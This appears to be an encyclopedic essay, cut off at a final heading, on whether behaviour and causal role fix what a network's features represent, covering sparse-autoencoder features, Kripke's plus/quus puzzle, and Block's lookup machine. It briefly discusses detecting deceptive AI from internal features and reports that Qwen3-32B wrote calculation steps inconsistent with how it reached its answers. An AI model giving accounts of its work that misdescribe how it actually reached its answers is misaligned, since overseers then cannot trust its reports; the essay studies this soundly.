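# Whether behaviour and causal role across contexts fix what a model's internal features represent

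## What it means for a feature to represent something

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by studying the computations inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what AI systems do. Much of the work is finding features, which are parts or patterns of a network's internal activity that researchers treat as single units, and naming them after things in the world, such as a bridge, a plural noun or a true statement. Giving a feature such a name implies that it represents that thing, or stands for it, as a word stands for an object. Philosophers have long asked what makes one thing represent another, and whether the causes and effects of a state can settle what it is about. The question has practical importance for interpretability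 researchers because they choose names mostly from evidence about a feature's causes and effects.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A well-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in the model that became strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the search that found the feature had used only text.

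A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at a given layer, for a given input, are the model's activations at that layer. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the entries, and an input can move the activations far along it or not at all.

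Templeton and colleagues assumed that models encode concepts as directions, and that a model can hold more of these than it has dimensions because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. To find them they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few items in a large stock. If x stands for the activations, the rebuilt version is

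x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how active that feature is on the input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂, and also penalises total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to leave most features at zero. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which about 65 per cent never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average fewer than 300 were active at once, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Training did not specify that any feature should represent bridges; the researchers named the features afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activated each one most.

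The researchers then checked the label "Golden Gate Bridge" in two ways. First, they tested specificity, meaning that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the strongest activations scored high. Second, they tested influence on behaviour by holding the feature at ten times its highest natural value, and the studied model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

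The name fits less well when the feature is weakly active. The feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study, points out that the median activation scored as irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates by eye from the graph that the name suits fewer than a tenth of activations. This is a fair complaint about the name but a weaker one about the model, since the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activity may signal low confidence that the bridge is present, that the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or that the name may slightly misdescribe what the feature does.

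These explanations differ on what the feature represents. If weak activity signals low confidence, weak activity on another landmark is a slight mistake about the bridge. If the feature's name is wrong, the same activity may be a correct response to something broader, such as the sights of San Francisco, with the bridge as the central case. Other readings also fit the strong activations, such as "someone is discussing the bridge" or "the bridge is likely to come up in the next few words".

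Researchers hope to detect deceptive AI systems from their internal activity, so a finding that a model believes one thing while asserting another, or that it intends harm, may depend on the name someone gave a feature. Even an accurate name can mislead. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to deception in a language model, warn that a model's knowing about lies is different from its lying.

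### Vehicle and content

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects examples from well-known papers. In one paper, features are inside the network, contained in early layers and connected by weights, but a few lines away they are properties of a picture, such as a dog's head. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the content, if the label is right, is the bridge.

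Researchers do not yet agree on how to use the word "feature". *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for the pattern in the input and calls the direction that encodes the pattern a "feature vector". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, define a feature as a region of activation space of a certain geometric kind and leave open whether the region means anything. Their definition is safer for asking about content, because it lets a researcher identify a feature without first deciding what it represents. The use of "representation" varies too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that machine-learning papers often apply it to any intermediate pattern of activity, while philosophers reserve it for states whose function is to carry content.

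The distinction also separates discoveries about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, from discoveries about vehicles, such as whether it does so with one neuron or with a direction spread over thousands. The question about vehicles is open as well, because, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, the features an autoencoder finds are not the only way to divide up a model's activity.

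In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan describes an adding device using two mappings. The first picks out the device's physical states as symbols, and the second assigns numbers to those symbols. Whenever the device enters the states for 2 and 3, they cause it to enter the state for 5. The causal interactions are all among the physical states, or vehicles, and the numbers come in only with the second mapping. Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content* that such mappings are easy to come by. For example, if every number in the assignment is doubled, the same states stand for 4, 6 and 10, and the device still adds. If the states stand for one set of numbers and not the other, something besides the existence of a mapping must make it so.

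### What makes a label true, and what justifies it

The constitutive question is which facts give a state its content. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, considers a man who judges that the sun is bright and asks which natural facts give his judgement that content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends the question to AI systems, where the candidate facts include the structure and activity of the network and conditions in its environment. The evidential question is which observations entitle a researcher to believe that a feature represents a given thing.

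Interpretability researchers have several tools for gathering such observations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, it can learn to distinguish true sentences from false ones using the activations from labelled examples. The other common tools are interventions, in which researchers change the activations and record the effect on the output.

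- Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting its activity to zero.
- Patching copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output follows the copied part.
- Steering pushes activity along a chosen direction, or holds a feature at a chosen level, as in the experiment that had Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as a bridge.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from probes and interventions than the results support. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, then information about refusal is available at that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both that layer's activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they influence refusal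 under the conditions tested, but this may not be the mechanism the model ordinarily relies on. Hu and colleagues add that a single intervention effect can fit several accounts of what the altered component does.

Experiments can still rule out many interpretations of a feature. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same typo in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not represent misspelling in general, and it was active on division by zero, so it did not represent only misspelling in code. They concluded that it represents errors in code. But the feature could instead represent that an error message is about to appear, which is also consistent with these results. When the researchers forced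 the feature on during a correct program, the model made up an error message, as both interpretations predict. Another experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value and added a fresh prompt at the end of the faulty program, the model rewrote the code without the bug, which is hard to explain if the feature only represents an upcoming error message. Templeton and colleagues describe this result as delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt.

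Even if experiments of this kind removed every doubt about what a feature represents, the constitutive question could remain open. If a feature is active on every French sentence in a test of a million sentences and on nothing else, a researcher has excellent grounds for calling it a French feature. Those grounds are equally good whether the feature's content comes from its training, its present effects or something else. Conversely, if training history fixes content but the company has deleted all records of the training, the constitutive question has an answer that nobody can use to find out what a particular feature represents.

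Uncertainty about a label can therefore have two sources. A researcher may lack evidence that a further experiment would supply, or the content may be indeterminate, in which case all the relevant facts fit two or more incompatible contents and no experiment would help. It takes a substantial argument to get from not knowing what a feature represents to there being no fact about what it represents. Saul Kripke's sceptic about meaning needs such an argument on the reading that Miller defends in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, because on that reading the sceptic uses questions about knowledge to reach a conclusion about the facts.

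### Three tests for an account of content

An account of what fixes a feature's content has to select one content over its rivals, allow the feature to misrepresent, and show how the content helps explain what the system does. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, lists the first two among the conditions that philosophers widely accept. She adds that most of them want the account to be naturalistic, meaning that it must explain meaning without presupposing it. Such an account can't explain why the bridge feature represents the bridge by appealing to how its discoverers interpreted it.

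It is hard to single out one thing that an internal state represents. In Egan's standard example, a frog has an internal state that makes its tongue shoot out at passing flies. Philosophers have proposed that the state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. At an ordinary pond the three usually occur together, so the frog's successes do little to determine which one the state represents. Ryder describes a related difficulty with generality. Anything that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, yet someone can recognise a tuba without knowing what a brass instrument is. By the same reasoning, a feature whose activity indicates the Golden Gate Bridge also indicates a suspension bridge and a landmark in California. An account of representation that gives no way to select among these leaves the feature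 with several candidate contents, even though its label names only one.

Whether a state's activation is correct or mistaken depends on what the state represents. When a frog in a laboratory snaps at a metal pellet, it has made a mistake if its state represents flies, but not if the state represents small dark moving things. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a similar case in a network. The "coffee" feature might represent coffee and activate on coffins in error, or it might represent a run of letters and activate correctly. Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature on in conversations where it would have been inactive. On the natural reading, this made the model misrepresent those conversations as being about the bridge. But if a feature represents anything that can make it active, then it correctly represents the researchers' interference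 too. Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem.

A network would run the same way if nobody ever spoke of content, so claims about content need to explain something. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) compares a theory of information processing to a wiring diagram and asks what labelling the nodes adds to it. One can compute Claude 3 Sonnet's output probabilities from its activations and weights without mentioning California. Shea answers that the labels show how the system deals with its surroundings. The wiring would be the same in any environment, and content explains how such wiring performs a task in this one. He takes content to be a real property of the system, made up of facts about its internal organisation and its relations to the world. Egan agrees that talk of content is useful but denies that it belongs to the theory proper.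 She holds that the computation, together with facts about the environment, already explains the system's success, and that the choice of a content depends in part on what the theorist wants to explain. On Shea's view, a feature label can be true regardless of who reads it, whereas on Egan's, two research groups with different aims might correctly give one feature different labels.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) invokes a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who holds that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not. Defining a feature's content as everything that activates it does not meet this challenge. The definition gives every feature exactly one content, which seems to solve the selection problem, but it also means that no feature could ever be wrong. Explaining a feature's activity by saying that something it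 represents was present would then amount to saying that something had activated it.

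## Whether dispositions to behave fix a meaning

One family of theories holds that a system's behaviour settles what its states and symbols mean. Behaviour here has to include the system's dispositions, meaning what it would do in various circumstances, even ones that never arise. A glass that never leaves its cupboard is still fragile, because it would break if something struck it. Most of the debate has been about what human speakers mean by the plus sign, but its results apply more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes a remark by the philosopher Paul Boghossian that the arguments apply to anything with content, mental or not, because they use only facts about content and none about what has it. If dispositions cannot fix what a person means by "+", the same problem arises for a language model's "+" and for a feature inside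 the model.

On the simplest theory, a person means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer any question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum of x and y. She means cat by "cat" if she is disposed to apply the word to cats. Defenders of the theory want to reduce meaning to something else, so their description of the dispositions can't mention what the speaker means, intends or ought to say.

In *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, Guardo uses an invented word to show why it is attractive to think that dispositions fix meaning. Suppose people have used "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, and they now come across a shade they have never seen. Nothing they have said settles whether the word applies to it, but they were presumably already disposed to apply the word or withhold it. Dispositions cover cases that past use leaves open, and Kripke's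 argument challenges this advantage.

### Plus and quus

Kripke set out the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Imagine a speaker who has only ever added numbers below 57. (Everyone's past sums have some upper limit, so the particular number doesn't matter.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

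x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus exactly as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to say which fact makes it false. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, Miller describes the sceptic as granting unlimited knowledge of the speaker's past behaviour, her dispositions, her inner life and how the people around her speak. The sceptic then asks what in all of this constitutes her meaning plus, without doubting her memory or her arithmetic. On this reading the question is constitutive, and more evidence would not answer it.

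She might say that she learned a general rule and not just a list of examples. Two equations are enough to define addition for all the whole numbers:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Here S(y) is the next number after y, and the equations hold for all x and y. The sceptic will ask what makes her word "all" cover every number, and not just those below 57. Any rule she cites consists of words or symbols, and the sceptic can raise the same question about those.

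A more natural reply is that, had someone asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have said 125. This appeal to dispositions rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. Kripke responded by redefining the function so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers small enough for her to add, and gives 5 for all others. Miller calls the new function "skaddition". Plus and skaddition give the same answer to every sum she can work out, so her dispositions to answer such questions cannot show which she means.

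### Finitude, error and normativity

Kripke raised three objections to the dispositional theory, and a reply to one often does not answer the others.

Skaddition illustrates the finitude objection. Addition has answers for infinitely many pairs of numbers, more than any person could give. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing all their digits. Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that numbers between 1 and 2 can also be too long to add if they have enough decimal places. Guardo points out that the objection's name is slightly misleading, since a person might have infinitely many dispositions that still covered only a finite part of the addition table. A language model has a comparable limit in its context window, the most text it can take in at once, so nobody can give it a sum whose digits do not fit.

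The error objection concerns sums small enough for the speaker to work out. Take a speaker who always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes the 8, drops the 1, adds the remaining 1 and 1, and answers 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means the function computed by adding each column and discarding the carry, and 28 is the correct answer for that function. As in the disjunction problem, all her errors then count as correct, so we can't say, as we want to, that she means addition and gets it wrong.

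The normativity objection would remain even if a speaker's dispositions were infinite and flawless. A dispositional theory describes how she will answer 68 + 57. Kripke thought that if she means addition by "+", this bears on how she should answer, whether or not she does, and he called the relation between meaning and use "normative, not descriptive".

### Extending dispositions beyond anyone's reach

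Simon Blackburn answered the finitude objection by pointing out that ordinary objects also have dispositions they could never display. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Blackburn argued that a speaker likewise has an extended disposition to give the sum of two numbers too large for her to add, because her ordinary procedure would produce that sum if she could repeat it often enough.

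The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. The first is that using a procedure already amounts to following a rule, which is what the theory has to explain. The second, from Boghossian, is that the glass differs from the speaker. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing anything about it, but to imagine the speaker adding the enormous numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody takes this to show that she is capable of being world champion. Boghossian's objection seems right, because what the enlarged creature would do depends on how we imagine the enlargement.

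Miller illustrates the same problem with a calculation. Suppose we say that the speaker would give the sum under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory. If she meant subtraction by "+", she would then answer 68 + 57 with 11, and if she meant multiplication, with 3,876. Extra time and memory help her compute whichever function she means. To guarantee that she gives the sum, the theorist must add that she means addition, which makes the account circular.

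Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) offers a simpler reply, which Guardo describes in detail. When people add long numbers column by column, they are disposed, at each column, to add the two digits and any carry and write down the result. A speaker would die before finishing an enormous sum, but she is able to do any one of the steps. Warren says that these linked dispositions make up a composite disposition to give the sum. Guardo finds this reply promising, and it doesn't require supposing that the speaker has an enlarged brain. A sceptic could still ask why the steps should be linked in the usual way at columns nobody will ever reach, but that objection is harder to press than the one against Blackburn's reply. Warren's proposal also depends on the speaker carrying correctly, so it needs a separate answer to the error objection.

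Paul Horwich rejects one of the assumptions behind the finitude objection. In *Explaining Intentionality*, Horwich (2008) argues that the main obstacle to a naturalistic account of what words are about is an inflated view of truth. On his deflationary view, truth has no deep nature to discover. To call "snow is white" true is roughly to say that snow is white. He treats reference the same way, so a theory of meaning need not show how a speaker's use of a word picks out the infinite addition table. It only has to find the property that gives the word its meaning. In a passage that Devitt quotes, Horwich identifies this property with "whatever best explains the word's overall deployment".

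This allows for error, since the best explanation of a speaker's answers may combine a basic pattern of use with lapses of attention. It is less effective against the sceptic, who can accept a deflationary view of truth and still ask why the basic pattern belongs to a word for plus and not to a word for skaddition. Horwich could reply that skaddition makes for a worse explanation, because it includes a cut-off that plays no part in producing the speaker's answers. That reply relies on a standard for ranking explanations, much as David Lewis relied on some properties being more natural than others. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* raises a different difficulty: if meanings are entities, as Horwich assumes in line with common sense, then dispositions to use words cannot constitute them. It leaves open whether to reject the theory or the common-sense requirement that meanings be entities.

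### Stable dispositions in normal conditions

To deal with error, Warren restricts which dispositions count. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out his three conditions:

- A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is general if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given class.
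- A judgement is stable if the proportion of conflicting answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts.

A person means addition if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable across normal situations. If she forgets to carry a digit when drunk, she has made a mistake, because she would carry it when sober and given many attempts.

This works well for the occasional slip but not for the speaker who never carries. If she is sober, rested and consistent, her answer of 28 meets all three conditions. To count her habit as interference, Warren would need a reason that doesn't assume she is trying to add. Berg describes a similar case, in which someone with a clear head calls both elms and beeches "elms" in good light. On Warren's theory, that person means elm-or-beech by the word, even though they would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that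 "elm" names only one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a circularity objection to dispositional accounts that appeal to normal conditions. A speaker who reliably answers with the sum might mean addition and be right, or mean some quus-like function and be reliably wrong. A description of normal conditions would have to exclude all of the infinitely many possibilities of the second kind, and it is hard to see how it could do so without saying that she means addition. Warren's own definition of "normal" contains no semantic terms, so it isn't openly circular. The objection to it is that it either fails to exclude the rivals or excludes them only by relying on the notion of meaning. Some philosophers conclude from such difficulties that meaning is irreducible.

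Berg also constructs a rival that satisfies the stability condition. Under "temporal quaddition", the speaker quadds on attempts whose number is prime and adds on all the others. Someone who always answers with the sum can depart from this rule only on prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 168 of the first thousand numbers and 78,498 of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. So by Warren's test her answers are stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Warren could amend the test to pick the function with the fewest departures, which would favour addition here. But the amended test would again assign the no-carry function to the speaker who never carries, since her answers fit it perfectly.

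Warren accepts that speakers will make some errors even in normal situations. Berg thinks this concession is fatal, because if dispositions in normal situations set the standard, no standard is left by which those responses count as errors. This objection doesn't seem to hold for isolated slips, which Warren can measure against the speaker's more general pattern, but it does apply to errors that are part of the pattern.

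Guardo thinks these theories share an older problem, which he calls the problem of privilege. People answer differently when rested than when exhausted. A dispositional theory has to explain why the rested answers determine meaning, and it can't give as its reason that those answers are correct. Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem whenever a model answers differently under different prompts or settings and they have to decide which answers show what it means.

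### The whole body of dispositions

Jackman thinks that Kripke's objections succeed against the simple theory only because it ties each meaning to one kind of disposition. On the alternative he defends, an interpreter considers everything a speaker accepts or would accept, and assigns the meanings that make the best sense of the whole. Every disposition helps determine what the speaker means, though any of them can lead her to make mistakes. Someone who calls a distant raccoon "a cat" at dusk is mistaken because she would call it a raccoon up close, and because she believes that cats do not turn into raccoons when you approach them.

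This gives a better account of the speaker who never carries. If she would count two piles of nineteen coins, get thirty-eight, and be troubled that this disagreed with her answer of 28, then most of her use fits addition and the missing carry is an error. If her counting, her shopping and her other beliefs about numbers all agreed with 28, we could reasonably conclude that she meant something else. The simple theory can't distinguish these cases because it is based only on her answers to sums, which are the same in both.

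Jackman also finds dispositions that apply to sums too long for a person to finish. Someone shown two unreadably long numbers with 5 written underneath as their sum will reject it, which is enough to exclude skaddition. Asked to add 1 to an enormous number ending in 7, she will change the 7 to an 8 without reading the other digits. She will also accept x + S(y) = S(x + y) for numbers whose ends she cannot see, and she feels no need to check how big they are, as someone who meant a function with a cut-off ought to.

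Jackman calls these examples only a start, because they do not exclude every rival. The test with the 5 would not rule out a function that differs from the true sum by a single digit, and only for numbers too long to read. He grants that indeterminacy over such numbers would still be somewhat paradoxical, because people expect mathematical terms to have exact meanings, though they do not expect this of "red" or "table". But he finds it less worrying than Kripke's original puzzle, since the sceptic cannot give a concrete example of a sum on which plus and its rival differ. This is the strongest of the dispositional replies, but it relies on a principle for deciding which interpretation makes the best sense of the whole, and the dispositions do not supply that principle.

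### Correction by a community

In his own answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gave up looking for a fact about the speaker and asked when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They are entitled to when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and her wrong answers look like miscalculations, unlike 5 for 68 + 57. The practice of saying what others mean is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does. On this account, the speaker who says 28 presents no puzzle, because other people would correct her and expect her to accept the correction.

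The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why many philosophers think that this answer undermines itself. The answer requires rules for when it is proper to say that someone means addition. If no facts determine which rule anyone is following, then no facts determine which of these rules people are following either. A whole community can also be wrong. Berg mentions a case from Boghossian (1989) about cows that look like horses. Even if everyone would call a certain cow "a horse" on a foggy night, their agreement alone cannot make the word correct. Communities are also finite, so their shared dispositions do not rule out a version of quus that differs from plus in calculations beyond any their members will ever do.

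Guardo, in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025), accepts much of the sceptic's conclusion but still explains meaning in terms of dispositions. He proposes that we think of meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions, or as the stability of a single speaker's dispositions over time, rather than as a standard of correctness. This would account for successful communication. But it would make it hard to say that a feature misrepresents, because the proposal gives up the standard by which the feature would be wrong.

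The force of the normativity objection depends on what "normative" means, which philosophers dispute. On a strong reading, meaning addition by "+" obliges the speaker to answer 125, whatever she wants. Daniel Whiting defends a view of this kind, while Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss are among those who reject it. On a weak reading, meaning addition only makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect, and nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022), Boghossian treats the phrase in this weak sense, as a new label for something very familiar. Even the weak reading is a problem for dispositional theories, since they have to explain what makes an answer incorrect. It also suits features, because a feature can represent a bridge incorrectly without being under any obligation.

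### Language models and long sums

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They compare a model's training text to the speaker's finite past use, and argue that success on a fixed set of test questions, even unfamiliar ones, does not show that the model has acquired a rule. Their experiments test whether models keep following the same rule as the cases grow.

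For addition, they fine-tuned small pretrained models on 50,000 sums, using numbers up to a set length. They then tested the models on numbers up to that length and on slightly longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
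| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Two older models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only about a third of the sums right when the sums were no longer than those in training, so their failure on longer ones means little. The column markers mark which column each digit belongs to, but not how to add or carry.

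The abstraction tests used ten models, of which the largest were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to produce the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a matching problem about a laboratory's ceramic blanks. Over 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formula. Barman and colleagues then raised the largest quantity in each problem to thirteen digits. Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although the Llama model still found the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time.

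The researchers tested none of the strongest current models. The largest models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and those in the table are far smaller. The researchers also switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The results therefore provide little evidence about what the best systems can do now. The thinking mode also raises Guardo's problem of privilege in practice, since someone has to decide whether the dispositions that count are those a model has with the mode on or off.

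Even for the models tested, the fall in accuracy is poor evidence that they mean something other than addition. The plus and quus problem does not predict such a collapse, although Barman and colleagues write that it does. Kripke's speaker gives the correct answer, 125, and even if a model added perfectly up to a million digits, the sceptic could still propose a function that differs from plus beyond that point. Failure does not establish a different meaning either, since people also do worse on longer sums and nobody supposes that they have switched to another function.

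The paper argues more convincingly that someone who had grasped the rule should get worse gradually, whereas these models fail abruptly. This suggests that the small models learned a method tied to the lengths they trained on. But the column markers, which give no instructions for adding, raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2 per cent, so part of the trouble was probably keeping track of digits. The researchers say they have not fully separated a model's ability to represent long numbers from its ability to apply the procedure. On Jackman's approach, a case for a different meaning would need wrong answers that follow a pattern and fit the rest of what the model does with numbers. Accuracy scores don't record which wrong answers a model gives.

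In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down the state of the calculation after each step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. Over all its calculations, it wrote the correct carry 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as it would have by always writing the same digit. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it filled the space for the result with zeros and reached a final state that would have given 100000. It then gave the correct answer, 96460, so it must have produced that answer by a different computation from the one it had written down.

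## Why identical behaviour can come from different internal representations

Knowing how a system would respond to every possible input would not tell a researcher what its internal states represent, because different internal processes can produce the same responses. The best-known philosophical argument for this uses an imaginary machine. Interpretability researchers have since found real examples in networks that do arithmetic.

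### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he meant having any thought or reason, not being clever. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, since people can type only a limited number of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and repeats the process.

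Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. Block concluded that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also bears on representation. When Aunt Bertha talks about the Golden Gate Bridge, she presumably has some state that is about the bridge and contributes to everything she says on the subject. Nobody could detect from the replies that the machine lacks such a state and has only many stored sentences containing the word "bridge", connected only by the search.

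The machine is impossible to build, because no physical device could store its table. Block himself estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to them, but it limits what the example can show about real systems, since any real system that converses well for an hour must use a method that needs less storage. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by its conversation, and denies that a memorising machine could pass it.

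A critic might also object that a person with unlimited life and memory could talk forever, while any lookup table would run out. Block replies that to describe such a person, we have to say which of her mental mechanisms stay the same as her memory grows. The critic therefore relies on facts about her internal workings, as Block thinks we must. Blackburn's appeal to what a speaker would do with enormous numbers faced a similar problem.

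The lookup table leaves open the possibility that intelligent behaviour can come from more than one kind of process. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose psychology works differently. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent.

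The argument also doesn't show that any existing system resembles the table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that people who think language models merely match patterns in text are treating them as approximations of Block's machine. They argue that findings about the models' internals make this view increasingly hard to hold, although some of what the models do is still memorisation.

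### Adding on a circle

The lookup table for modular addition would be small enough to build. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo the prime number 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a kind of delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

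By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two points using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

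For example, suppose the method adds 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The resulting point, (0.87, 0.5), is at 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

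With 113 numbers on a single circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles, with different values of k, and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Nanda and colleagues found five important values of k in their main network. Removing any one of them made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else from its output scores reduced its error by 70 per cent.

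During training, the network's internals changed while its behaviour stayed nearly the same. Between roughly the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, its performance hardly changed on either the training pairs or the others, but removing the five circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs. The network was changing from recalling those answers to calculating them.

### The clock and the pizza

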